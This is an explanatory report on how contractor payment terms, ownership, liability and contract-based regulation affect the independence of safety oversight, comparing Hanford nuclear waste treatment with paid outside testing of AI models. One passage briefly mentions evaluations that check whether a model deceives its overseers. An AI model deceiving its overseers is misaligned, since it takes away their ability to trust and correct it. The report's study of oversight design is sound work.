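# Contractor incentives and the independence of outsourced safety oversight

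## What does it mean to outsource safety oversight?

Safety oversight means checking that a hazardous activity or a risky product is acceptably safe, and it includes whatever power the checker has to act on its findings. Outside firms become involved in two ways. A government can give a dangerous job to a private company and do the checking itself, as in some nuclear clean-up. Or a company that makes a risky product can hire another organisation to check it, as in some testing of artificial intelligence (AI) models.

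In 1996 the US Department of Energy signed contracts with two teams of companies as a first step towards treating the radioactive waste at Hanford, a former weapons-material site in Washington State. Under the terms described in *Contracting Out*, the department's own chapter on moving work to private firms, a company would raise the money for a treatment plant, build it on government land, own it and run it. The department would pay a set price for each unit of treated waste that met its specifications. The company would receive nothing for building or running the plant until it delivered such waste, which could take eight to ten years. The department kept the job of regulating nuclear safety and created an office to do it.

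The AI case comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms on which outside organisations test its models before release. OpenAI gives testers early versions of a model and, for some tests, versions without the usual safeguards. It offers every tester compensation, either direct payment or subsidised use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

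At Hanford the government outsourced the hazardous work but kept the oversight public. OpenAI does the hazardous work of building the model itself and buys part of the oversight. In this report, a contractor is a firm that does hazardous work for a customer. A developer is a company that trains and releases AI models, and a vendor is a firm or non-profit that checks an AI company's systems, whether it works for a fee or only receives access. An overseer is anyone who does the checking, public or private.

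### When a public overseer buys its reviews

The two arrangements can combine when a public overseer hires outsiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, advised the Department of Energy on Hanford for three and a half years. For part of that work, NRC staff relied on a research centre that the commission sponsors to analyse the waste chemistry and the possible radiation doses from accidents.

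Hiring of this kind creates a conflict of interest when the experts also work for the party under inspection. In the late 1990s the commission was considering whether to regulate the Department of Energy's facilities, and was buying much of its technical advice from the department's laboratories. Travers (1999), in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reported on a search for other suppliers. Staff identified 28 technical areas where a conflict could arise, advertised them, and received 215 statements of capability from 72 firms and universities. They found workable alternatives in 24 areas. But in 23 of those 24, at least some of the candidates had potential conflicts too, and in seven areas every workable candidate did. In criticality safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions, all the qualified firms had long work histories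 at the department's nuclear sites.

Travers expected the existing procedures, including waivers, to deal with most of these potential conflicts. The pattern has an ordinary cause, which is that people tend to learn a specialised and dangerous technology by working for the organisations that operate it. An overseer looking for expertise will therefore often find it among those organisations' past suppliers.

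Something similar is now happening in AI. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the office would spend €9.08 million on outside contractors to help it monitor compliance. One contract, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, went to a group led by the research non-profit FAR.AI. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply the office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models. SecureBio (2026), a member of the group, announced that it would develop the biological tests and that it had already won a similar contract from the US government. OpenAI lists a SecureBio virology test among the outside evaluations it supports, so SecureBio's tests serve both a regulator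 and a company under its jurisdiction. This is the kind of overlap that the commission's staff were looking for in 1998, though it is not evidence of bias, and OpenAI does not identify which testers accept payment.

### The principal-agent problem

These arrangements are difficult because they create what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do something for it. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more than the principal about how carefully it is working and what the work really costs. A homeowner, for example, can see that a new roof is finished but not how many nails the roofer left out. The principal has to base payment on something it can observe, which gives the agent a reason to supply that thing whether or not the rest of the work is good.

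GAO's *Alternative Financing and Contracting Strategies for Cleanup Projects* (1998), a study by the office that audits federal spending for Congress, describes an example of this gap in knowledge. At Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy site in Tennessee, a contractor demolished a powerhouse under a contract that rewarded it for beating a cost target. It finished six months early and $5 million under the target. Site officials later said that the contractor had earned most of its cost bonus by hiring subcontractors for less than the amounts in its own bid. Part of the saving was therefore already in the original estimate, which the contractor understood better than the department did. The department then limited how much bonus a contractor could earn this way.

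The usual remedy is for the principal to appoint an overseer to watch the agent. But the overseer is an agent too, so it matters a great deal whose agent it is. When a government outsources hazardous work, it is the principal of both the contractor and the public overseer. Its interests are mixed, since it wants the waste treated cheaply and on time as well as safely, but it does not profit from a lenient inspection. When a developer hires a vendor for safety oversight, the vendor is the agent of the developer it inspects. The public, which bears much of the risk, is not a party to the contract.

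A developer can still have good reasons to want an honest answer. It does not want to release a model that harms its customers, and its own staff may share blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, values outside assessors for their independent methods, specialist knowledge and fresh perspective, though it holds that they cannot replace internal safety work. These are plausible reasons to want a candid private report, but a developer that wants one may be much less keen on a candid public one.

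### How the contractor earns its money, and who owns the plant

Contractors usually do hazardous work under one of two kinds of contract. A cost-reimbursement contract repays the contractor's allowed costs and adds a fee. A fixed-unit-price contract pays a set amount for each accepted unit of output, and nothing for work that produces no accepted units.

The difference is easy to write down. Suppose a contractor spends *C* and delivers *q* accepted units at a price of *p* each. Under a fixed-unit price its profit is *pq* − *C*. Under cost reimbursement with a flat fee *F*, the government pays *C* + *F*, and the profit is *F*. One more dollar of cost, if it brings no additional output, takes a dollar from the contractor in the fixed-unit case. In the reimbursement case it takes nothing, provided the government accepts the cost as allowable. Real contracts include many mixtures. Three of the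 types that GAO described in the department's clean-up programme cover most of the range:

| Contract type | What the government pays | Who carries the risk of rising costs | When agencies generally use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus award fee | Allowed costs, plus a fee that officials set by judgement | Almost entirely the government | The work is hard to define, or something other than cost has priority, such as nuclear safety |
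| Cost plus incentive fee | Allowed costs, plus a fee that depends on meeting a cost target | Mostly the government, partly the contractor | The work is fairly well defined but major uncertainties remain |
| Fixed price per unit | A set price per unit, usually with a guaranteed minimum quantity | Almost entirely the contractor | A minimum amount of work is known in advance |

The Department of Energy had reasons to be unhappy with reimbursing companies for their costs. Of the 80 major projects that GAO counted between 1980 and 1996, the department abandoned 31 after spending more than $10 billion on them. It completed 15, which on average cost 63% more than originally estimated and finished 71 months late. Fixed prices were meant to move that risk to the companies. GAO agreed that they could if the job was clearly defined, the technology was proven and the results were easy to verify. Where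 those conditions were missing, for example because nobody knew exactly what was in the waste, GAO warned that a fixed price could lead to higher costs and longer delays than reimbursement.

Fixed prices also make it harder to change the work once it has begun. Under the older contracts, department managers could do so without anyone putting an explicit price on the change. Under a fixed price, the two sides have to negotiate the cost of each change. That would include adding any safety feature the contract does not already require.

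Ownership of the plant is a separate choice. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the government owns the plant and a company runs it. *Contracting Out* describes such companies as acting "more as an extension of the Department" than as true private enterprises. In a contractor-owned, contractor-operated plant, the company finances, owns and runs the facility, and the customer buys only its output. At Hanford, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE-RL Regulatory Unit Position on the Tank Waste Remediation System* (1999), the contractor had to finance and design the plant, obtain the permits, build it, operate it and finally shut it down. The department supplied the waste and continued to own it.

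Private ownership adds to a project's cost because investors want a return for the risk they take. GAO examined a planned waste plant in Idaho with construction costs of $244.6 million in 1998 dollars and calculated that full private financing would add $137.9 million, or about 56 cents per dollar of construction. If the government instead made progress payments during construction, the financing cost would fall to $47.1 million. GAO cautioned against treating the difference as a simple saving, because the government would take back the risk that the plant never worked.

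It also matters whether the plant has other customers. In 1993 a private company opened a laundry near Hanford for radioactively contaminated work clothes. Hanford provided nearly 70% of its business, and other nuclear sites provided the rest. A plant for treating tank waste can have only one customer, the government, which may have no other plant to use. GAO noted that private ownership could create a monopoly in this way. An overseer who closed an unsafe plant could then leave the government with no way to treat the waste.

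Ownership also affects how much control the government has over daily operations. According to Piper (1998), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) Recommendation 92-4 Implementation Plan*, the department's tank-waste managers at Hanford directly managed all operations at the government-owned facilities but would manage none at the privately owned ones. *Contracting Out* predicted that the terms of the contract would become the department's main means of keeping even limited control over safety at such plants.

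### Four tests of independence

Independence, for an overseer, is the freedom to look, judge, report and act without suffering a loss at the hands of the party it is checking. Four questions help to establish how much of it an overseer has:

1. Who pays the overseer, and who selects it?
2. To whom does it report?
3. What may it see?
4. What may it publish, and what may it stop?

A town might employ a building inspector. It pays her salary, and the builder has no say in which inspector comes. She reports to the town's building department and may enter the site at set stages, such as before the walls close over the wiring. Her findings go into a public file, and she has stop-work authority, the right to order an activity to stop.

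Now suppose the builder hires her privately. She has the same training and inspects the same wiring, but the builder chose her, pays her and decides whether to hire her again. She sees only the rooms the builder opens and reports to the builder, and her contract may forbid her to show the findings to anyone else. If she finds a fault, she can only advise. This is an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the inspected party chooses and pays its inspector. It does not make her dishonest, but she could now lose future work over an unwelcome finding, and outsiders are less likely to learn of it.

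An arrangement can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. For example, a town could charge the builder a fee for the inspection but choose the inspector itself. A public overseer can also do badly on one of the tests. NRC staff recorded that the head of the Hanford safety office reported to the same manager as the official in charge of the waste programme, although the office was separate from procurement and had safety as its only task.

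Officials have not yet settled what to require of outside evaluators of AI. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, asked experts how independent evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be and what qualifications they should have.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

AI vendors supply three main kinds of checks, whose names overlap in everyday use. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, it might check whether the model can plan laboratory work or whether it deceives its overseers. Many earlier evaluations prompted the model the way a user asking a question would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

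Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, usually by attacking particular safeguards to find their weaknesses. In OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company described using more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, before it released GPT-4o.

Monitoring means that people or software continuously watch a system in use to flag or block harmful behaviour as it occurs. A monitoring vendor needs access for as long as the system runs, whereas an evaluator or red-teamer can finish its work with temporary access to a model before release. The vendor's access may include what the developer's customers are doing with the system.

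## How does paying per unit of output affect safety?

Under a fixed-unit price, the government pays a contractor for each container of treated waste, an output the government can count. The contractor earns nothing extra for checking the valves carefully or for stopping work when a reading looks wrong, so whether it does these things depends on what else it stands to gain or lose.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed what happens when an employer can measure only some of the work it wants done. In one of their examples, opponents of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, writing and creative thinking in favour of whatever the test covered. The same problem arises in a hazardous plant, where output is easier to measure than safety.

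Suppose the contractor's pay is *a* + *pq*, where *a* is a fixed sum, *p* is the price per accepted unit, and *q* is the number of accepted units. The contractor divides its limited attention between output and safety. In the simplest version of the model, an hour of attention is equally burdensome on either task, and beyond a certain point each further hour is more burdensome than the last. With any *p* above zero, only the hours spent on output earn extra money. The contractor therefore adds hours of output work until the pay for another hour no longer outweighs the burden, and spends none on safety.

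If *p* is zero, neither task earns extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do some work without a bonus and divide it between the tasks however the employer asks. From this they prove that if the job is worthless to the employer unless someone attends to the unmeasured part, the best contract of this kind pays a flat sum with no reward for output. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to financial risk.

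The result is so stark because the model treats the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes. In a milder version, the contractor does some safety work unprompted, and extra output work displaces only part of it. If the employer can measure output exactly, the best price becomes

*p* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on output, *B*₂ is the value of one more hour on safety, and *k* is the number of safety hours that each extra output hour displaces. In an invented example, an hour on output produces one unit worth $100, and an hour on safety is worth $150. If each extra hour of output displaces half an hour of safety work, the employer should pay $25 per unit. If it displaces 40 minutes, the employer should pay nothing per unit. If working on output makes the safety work easier, *k* is negative and the employer should pay more than $100 per unit. Much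 of the disagreement about privately run nuclear plants is about whether *k* is positive or negative.

Another remedy, besides changing the price, is to split the work into separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can do better by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. A salaried safety department and a public overseer are both examples. The split is harder to make when one decision affects both output and safety, as when a shift manager decides whether to stop the line.

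### Injuries among workers on piece rates

A piece rate is a fixed price per unit paid to an individual worker, so studying piece-rate workers can show whether people behave as the model predicts. As early as 1776, Adam Smith wrote that workmen on generous piece rates "are very apt to overwork themselves".

In *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury*, Bender, Green and Heywood (2012) examined whether piece rates are linked to injuries, using surveys of 34,044 private-sector employees across Europe from 2000 and 2005. About 13% were paid piece rates. Of these, 14.4% reported an injury caused by their work, compared with 7.5% of the others. Part of that gap arises because piece rates are common in manual and repetitive jobs, which are more dangerous anyway. A gap of about five percentage points remained after adjusting for workers' characteristics, occupation, industry, country, pace of work and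 many workplace hazards. They found no similar pattern for profit sharing or for bonuses that depend on a manager's judgement.

Bender and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the surveys. The surveys covered only people currently in work, so they missed anyone whom an accident had killed or disabled. They also questioned each person only once, which makes it hard to tell whether piece rates lead people to take risks or whether people who mind risk less choose piece-rate jobs. Artz and Heywood (2015), in *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, dealt with the second problem by following the same American workers over time. They found that injury risk rose substantially when manual workers moved to performance pay. Most earlier studies of single occupations had similar results. In two that Bender and colleagues review, Swedish loggers had more accidents under piece rates than under hourly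 pay, and American truck drivers on hourly wages had fewer accidents even after allowing for the miles they drove.

*Performance Pay and Work-Related Health Problems* (DeVaro and Heywood, 2017) suggests why an employer might keep such a scheme despite noticing the injuries. In British workplaces surveyed in 2004 and 2011, individual performance pay was associated with more ailments of the bones, muscles and joints. These ailments appeared to reduce product quality and financial results, but performance pay still improved financial results overall.

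This evidence supports the idea that people trade safety for output when they are paid only for output, even when they would be the ones injured. It is less informative about whole plants, because strained backs and chemical explosions have different causes, and a contractor paid a fixed price per unit can still pay its own staff salaries. Another important difference is that a piece-rate worker, unlike a private plant owner, usually does not own the machine.

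### When the contractor owns the plant

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how strongly to reward output depends on who owns the equipment. An employee who uses someone else's equipment and has a strong output bonus has a reason to run it hard and neglect its upkeep. An independent contractor who owns the equipment bears the loss if it deteriorates, so the customer can safely offer a high price per unit. The customer should do so, because an owner with weak output incentives may use the equipment too cautiously. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where a franchise holder keeps at least 90% of sales, while the manager of an otherwise similar company-owned restaurant typically receives no explicit incentive pay.

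This is a serious argument for the contractor-owned plant, but ownership only gives the contractor a financial reason to protect its own property. A small chance of contaminating the nearest town may not reduce the plant's value the way corrosion in a pipe does.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines how a private owner handles matters that a contract leaves out, using private prisons as its main example. A government can specify the number of beds, but it cannot foresee every way a company might save money, such as by hiring fewer or cheaper guards. The company can therefore reduce quality without breaking the contract.

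Let *e* be the effort, in dollars, that the person running the facility puts into finding savings. This effort saves *c*(*e*) and does damage worth *b*(*e*) to quality that the contract does not cover. Society gains the savings and loses both the damage and the effort, so the best level of effort makes *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) − *e* as large as possible. That happens where

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1

The dashes denote the effect of one more dollar of effort. At this point an extra dollar spent on looking for savings yields exactly one dollar after subtracting the damage. A private owner keeps the savings and bears the cost of the effort, while the damage falls on someone else. It therefore continues until

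*c*′(*e*) = 1

Savings become harder to find as effort increases, so the private owner always puts more effort into finding them than it should. If the last dollar of effort saves one dollar and does 40 cents of damage, the owner breaks even and society loses 40 cents.

Under public ownership, a manager needs the government's approval to change how the facility runs, and the government considers the damage before agreeing. But the manager receives at most half of any net gain, and less if the government could easily replace him or her, so public managers look for too few savings. They also have weaker incentives than private owners to think of improvements, because a private owner can get half the value of an improvement by negotiating a higher price, while a public manager may get less.

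Hart and colleagues conclude that private operation always costs less but may be better or worse in quality. Public operation is clearly preferable when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public managers are about as motivated as private ones to make them. Hazardous work often meets these conditions. The model may understate the problem because it assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, which excludes cases such as skipping a cheap inspection that would have prevented a very expensive accident.

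Competition can correct the private owner's error if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, since the owner then loses money when quality falls. People who live near a waste plant are not its customers, so they cannot take their business to another one. Liability could instead make the owner pay for the harm the plant causes.

### An illustrative example: whether to halt for ten days

The following numbers are invented to show how the price, the payment terms and liability interact. A plant makes three containers of treated waste a day. The contractor earns a margin of $120,000 on each, after the costs that it saves when the plant stands idle. Engineers find a fault that would take ten days to repair. Halting the plant would cost the contractor

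10 × 3 × $120,000 = $3.6 million

The repair would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by half a percentage point. On average, that is worth

0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million

If $3.6 million is also a fair estimate of what the delay costs everyone, society gains $6.4 million from the halt. But suppose that the contractor would lose no more than $300 million in an accident, however much harm it did. To the contractor, the reduction in risk is worth only

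0.005 × $300 million = $1.5 million

Halting the plant would cost the contractor $3.6 million and save it $1.5 million, so the contractor keeps the plant running. It would halt voluntarily only if its liability *L* satisfied 0.005 × *L* > $3.6 million, or *L* > $720 million.

Under cost reimbursement with a flat fee, the contractor halts because doing so costs it nothing and still saves it $1.5 million in expected liability.

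| Payment terms | Contractor's liability | Cost of halting to the contractor | Expected liability it avoids | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-unit price | $300 million | $3.6 million | $1.5 million | Keeps running |
| Fixed-unit price | $720 million | $3.6 million | $3.6 million | Indifferent |
| Fixed-unit price | $2 billion | $3.6 million | $10 million | Halts |
| Costs plus flat fee | $300 million | Nothing | $1.5 million | Halts |
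| Costs plus flat fee | None | Nothing | Nothing | Indifferent |

Reimbursement produces the right decision here, but it would produce the wrong one in some other cases. Suppose a different ten-day repair reduced the chance of the accident by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which would be worth $200,000 to society and $30,000 to the contractor. A reimbursed contractor would still halt, because it would gain $30,000 and the delay would cost it nothing, but the government would pay more for the delay than the repair was worth.

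Reimbursement does not always remove the pressure to keep running, either. If the halt made the contractor miss a milestone and lose $2 million of an incentive fee, it would carry on, because that loss is more than $1.5 million. The fixed-unit loss of $3.6 million assumes that the 30 missing containers are never delivered. A contractor that could deliver them later would lose less, so a smaller liability would be enough to make it stop.

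### Liability caps and indemnities

The $300 million limit in the example could come from several sources, including ordinary company law. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and its shareholders generally lose no more than they invested. A large firm can put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets of its own. If the subsidiary is worth $300 million, making it liable for $2 billion does not change the calculation, because it would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

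Insurance helps victims get compensated, but it also shifts the loss away from the company that controls the risk. The company keeps its incentive to prevent accidents only to the extent that the insurer charges it more for a dangerous plant. Setting that price well is difficult for accidents so rare that the insurer has few past cases to judge from.

In nuclear work, the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, also requires operators of commercial reactors to have cover for an accident and limits their total liability. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the required cover at about $660 million at the time. Most of it would come from a pool that all reactor owners would pay into after an accident, so the owner of the damaged reactor would pay only a small part. The act also provides an indemnity for the Department of Energy's contractors, under which the government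 pays claims that would otherwise fall on them.

There are good reasons for such a law. Companies might refuse the work without it, and a guaranteed fund helps victims more than a claim against a bankrupt subsidiary. But in the example, a full indemnity would reduce the contractor's expected saving from $1.5 million to zero. Under a fixed-unit price, liability would then give the contractor no reason to stop for even one day, which would cost it $360,000.

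### What the owner would lose anyway

So far the example has left out the contractor's own property. A serious accident could destroy the plant and end the income from it, and neither a liability cap nor an indemnity for claims by other people would replace them. If the plant and its future profits are worth *V*, and the accident would wipe them out, a contractor with $300 million of liability halts when

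0.005 × ($300 million + *V*) > $3.6 million

This requires *V* to be more than $420 million. An expensive plant with many years of work ahead could easily be worth that much to its owner, who would then make the right decision under a fixed-unit price without being ordered to.

The argument is weaker in some circumstances. If lenders financed most of the plant, they would bear part of the loss of *V*, although they may have their own engineers and insist on precautions. An accident may also harm people outside the plant but leave the plant in working order. *V* also shrinks as the contract nears its end, so an owner that would halt for repairs in the first year might not in the last.

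Safety and output can also depend on the same work. Repairing a pump that is likely to fail makes the plant safer and an interruption to production less likely. In this case *k* is negative, and a strong reward for output improves safety. The sale of American reactors provides the best available test of whether this happens in real nuclear plants.

### Reactors that changed owners

Until the late 1990s, most American nuclear reactors belonged to utilities, and regulators set their prices to cover their costs. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which earned the market price for each unit of electricity. The change resembled a move from cost reimbursement to payment per unit at a fluctuating price.

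In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used a method called difference-in-differences. She measured how safety changed at the sold reactors after their sale, then subtracted the change over the same period at the reactors that utilities kept. This removes any improvement that affected the whole industry, so the remaining difference is an effect of the sales, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

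Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, the median of which took place in 2001. In an article for the London School of Economics about the research, Hausman (2014) reported less radiation exposure among workers and fewer fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. These events are rare, so the individual estimates were imprecise.

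Over the same period, the sold reactors produced more electricity. In the leading study of output, described in Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019), the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated a gain of about 10% relative to the reactors that stayed with utilities. The gain was worth roughly $2.5 billion in revenue, and higher operating and capital costs offset about 14% of that. Most of the gain came from spending less time shut down, which on its own could mean either better or more hurried maintenance. Hausman's results favour the first explanation. She suggests that the new owners took more care to avoid the incidents that cause long shutdowns because an idle reactor in a competitive market loses a great deal of money.

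Other researchers have retested both findings, and the increase in output has held up better than the safety improvement. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, still found the increase in output after adding more years of data. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the most common safety measure, unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they regarded as errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*.

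Even if Lei and Tsai are right, output rose after the sales and the routine safety measures did not visibly worsen, contrary to what sceptics of private ownership expected. It is less certain that the sales made reactors safer. None of these studies can directly measure the most important risk, the chance of a catastrophe. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small incidents also have a lower risk of a large one. That is reasonable when both have the same cause, such as poor maintenance, but a plant could drop a precaution that matters only in a once-in-a-century accident without affecting any of her four measures.

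The reactor results may also depend on American conditions. Benson extended the analysis of output to 38 countries and found large improvements in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none elsewhere. A private company that buys a plant may not keep the profit from running it better. If the company remains a regulated monopoly, for example, much of the gain may go to its customers. Benson expected reforms to work best where owners keep the extra revenue and the savings.

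Hausman's explanation relies heavily on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because the threat of a long shutdown makes carelessness expensive. She also regards limited liability as a clear reason why owners' incentives are too weak without regulation. And she warns that an owner whose plant is about to close might skip some repairs because it would have little future profit to protect.

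These conditions limit how far the reactor results apply to privatised waste treatment. The buyers of American reactors took over working plants of a familiar kind and could expect a large income from them. The builder of a new waste plant must make an unfamiliar process work before it earns anything. Its income stops when the waste is gone, so it will eventually reach the stage that Hausman worried about even if everything goes well.

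### How often the payment resets

Regulators had already encountered the conflict between pay and safety at ordinary utilities before most of these sales. Several state commissions had begun to reward or penalise utilities according to their reactors' capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of the maximum possible. The NRC does not control electricity prices, but it was concerned about the effect on safety. In July 1991, it published a policy statement drafted by its staff, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*.

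The staff believed that the existing schemes had only a small influence on safety, but they objected to particular designs. Some schemes had a sharp threshold, and a utility that narrowly missed its target had to bear much or all of the cost of buying replacement power. A manager just below the target near the end of the period would have a strong reason to postpone a shutdown for repairs. Measuring performance over short intervals could also encourage a utility to rush maintenance or restart a reactor before it was ready. The staff recommended a broad middle range of performance with no reward or penalty, and suggested averaging over three or four years. A plant that skips maintenance is likely to suffer the resulting breakdowns before a period that long ends.

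The California utility Pacific Gas and Electric offered its Diablo Canyon plant as an example of a better scheme. Under a 1988 settlement, the company carried the risk of equipment failures, long outages and new safety requirements for 28 years. It told the NRC that this gave it a reason to keep the plant in good condition. The company was defending its own contract, but its reasoning agrees with the model of ownership, in which owners look after equipment because they will still be using it later.

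A simple price per container has no sharp threshold, since each container earns the same amount, but the contractor's finances can create one. If a loan payment is due at the end of the month and the company needs 60 more containers to meet it, a halt that nominally loses $3.6 million could put it out of business. The contractor would then decide under the kind of pressure that the NRC wanted to keep out of electricity pricing, even though the contract sets no target.

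## What can an overseer do when it may intervene only on safety grounds?

A contractor that must deliver 60 more containers by the end of the month may keep running a plant that it should shut down, so someone outside the company needs the power to stop it. At Hanford, the Department of Energy gave that power to a new safety office. The office had a safety-only mandate, meaning it could halt the work if the contractor failed to keep it safe, but otherwise had no say in how the contractor ran its plant.

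### Why a fixed-price customer stops giving instructions

The Hanford contractor was going to mix the waste into molten glass, which traps the radioactive material as it hardens. Suppose a department official who wants more uniform glass tells the contractor to run its furnace more slowly. Under a fixed-unit price, the contractor would then have fewer containers to sell each month, so it will ask the department to pay for the change.

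The instruction also moves risk back to the government. If the furnace later clogs, the contractor can blame the slower speed, and the department may have to pay for the kind of failure that the fixed price was meant to protect it from. To keep that protection, a customer has to specify the glass it will accept and let the contractor decide how to run the furnace.

Contracts often include a procedure for disputes of this kind. A later contract, for a plant to treat salt waste at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, is one example. Under the Department of Energy's *Special Contract Requirements* (2019), the department's technical representative may interpret drawings and review reports, but may not add work, alter the contract's terms or interfere with the contractor's right to carry them out. The contractor must not follow an instruction that it thinks does any of these things.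 It has five working days to write to the contracting officer, the official with authority to change the contract, who either rules that the instruction was within the contract or promises a written change order. This contract repaid the contractor's allowable costs, so a contractor working at a fixed price would have even more reason to challenge an instruction.

### Regulation by contract

The Hanford safety office was the Office of Radiological, Nuclear and Process Safety Regulation, or the Regulatory Unit for short. Its head, the Regulatory Official, regulated only the privatised plant. The department expected the NRC to take over eventually, and wanted the Unit to act like an outside regulator in the meantime.

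A regulator such as the NRC normally writes general rules, invites the public to comment and then applies the rules to every company it licenses. The Unit had no such rules. The Department of Energy said the Unit's authority over the contractor was "derived solely from the terms" of the contract. Under this kind of regulation by contract, the safety regime has legal force because the company agreed to it.

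Some general law still applied. The contractor had to follow the department's regulations on radiation protection, quality assurance and the treatment of employees who report problems, as well as ordinary workplace-safety law. But the contract excluded the department's safety orders. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Overview and Summary of NRC Involvement with DOE in the Tank Waste*, published in 2001, those orders are not legal requirements on their own. The contractor instead proposed standards to suit its own plant, and the Unit decided whether to approve them. The regime had six stages:

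1. The contractor studied the hazards of its planned process and proposed a set of safety standards for the Unit to approve.
2. The Unit evaluated the contractor's first assessment of the plant's safety.
3. The contractor applied for permission to build, at least seven months before it needed an answer.
4. It applied again for permission to begin production.
5. The Unit determined how it would oversee the plant.
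6. The contractor applied for permission to deactivate the plant when the work was finished.

The safety documents behind these permissions formed the authorization basis. The Unit would also draft authorization agreements for construction, operation and deactivation. According to the Department of Energy's *Regulatory Unit Position on the Tank Waste Remediation System–Privatization Waste Treatment Plant* (1999), each agreement had to record the Unit's conclusion that the contractor could do the work safely, the Unit's permission to do it, and the contractor's commitment to keep to the terms. It took effect only when both the Regulatory Official and the contractor's general manager had signed it.

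The Unit needed the contractor's signature, but it held the stronger position at this stage because the contractor could not build or operate without an agreement. The contractor had to make the case that its plant would be safe, and the Unit could withhold its own signature until it had seen enough evidence.

Changing the rules later was harder. The contract incorporated eight governing documents, which covered matters such as how the Unit would approve standards, inspect the plant and respond to problems. The Regulatory Official and the contractor both had to agree to any revision, and a revision that affected cost or schedule had to go through a separate contract clause. If inspectors decided that their inspection programme was too weak, for example, they could not strengthen it without the consent of the company they inspected.

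The department let the contractor propose the standards so that they would fit the particular hazards of the work. NRC staff were uneasy about this. They observed that the regulator then had to analyse each proposal, whereas the NRC puts more of the burden on the applicant. The staff had many criticisms of how the approach worked in practice, but they did not think it was unsafe in principle. They expected that either method would probably produce requirements that achieved adequate safety.

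The Unit also had broad rights of access. Under the terms restated in the Department of Energy's position paper, the contractor had to provide offices at the plant for two full-time inspectors and space for up to four visitors. Once inspectors had passed the usual identity and safety checks, they had immediate access to any area open to regular employees. Members of the Unit could attend the contractor's internal design reviews and question the presenters. The Unit was also to release the contractor's regulatory submissions to the public where appropriate. This design was strong on two of the tests of independence, what an overseer may see and what it may publish.

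### Who could stop the work, and why

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2001 report describes the department's power to stop work at Hanford in two ways. In the main text, the department could use it "for safety concerns under the contract". The description in an appendix also covers "programmatic" concerns, which could include late deliveries or poor glass. If the appendix is right, the department could have stopped the plant for ordinary commercial reasons.

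The contract supports the narrower description, at least for the Regulatory Unit. In the Department of Energy's restatement of clause H.27b, the Regulatory Official could stop work if the contractor failed to provide the required levels of radiological, nuclear and process safety. This authority was "independent and distinctly severable" from the contracting officer's. Any power to stop work for other reasons would therefore have belonged to the contracting officer, who acted for the department as a customer.

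The restatement covers only the safety clauses, so it does not show whether the contracting officer had such a power. The appendix may also refer to different agreements, since it uses the plural "contracts" and the department had ended the privatisation contract before the NRC published the appendix.

The clause fits poorly with another part of the contract. The Unit could oversee process safety (the prevention of chemical accidents such as fires, explosions and toxic releases) but could not take enforcement action over it. Yet a failure of process safety was one of the grounds for stopping work, so the Unit could apparently halt the whole plant over a chemical hazard but not take a milder enforcement step.

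The Savannah River contract has a very different stop-work clause:

| | Privatised plant at Hanford | Salt waste plant at Savannah River |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping | Failure to provide the required levels of radiological, nuclear and process safety | Immediate danger, or any other environmental, safety or health reason in the government's interest |
| Who gives the order | The Regulatory Official | The contracting officer or a delegate, such as one of the department's facility representatives |
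| Warning | Established procedures and criteria whenever possible | Written notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless there is substantial harm or imminent danger |
| Restart | The Regulatory Official, after the contractor has corrected the problem | The contracting officer or a delegate, at their discretion |
| Compensation for delay | More time or money, unless the contractor's breach of contract led to the order | No extra time, fee or damages |

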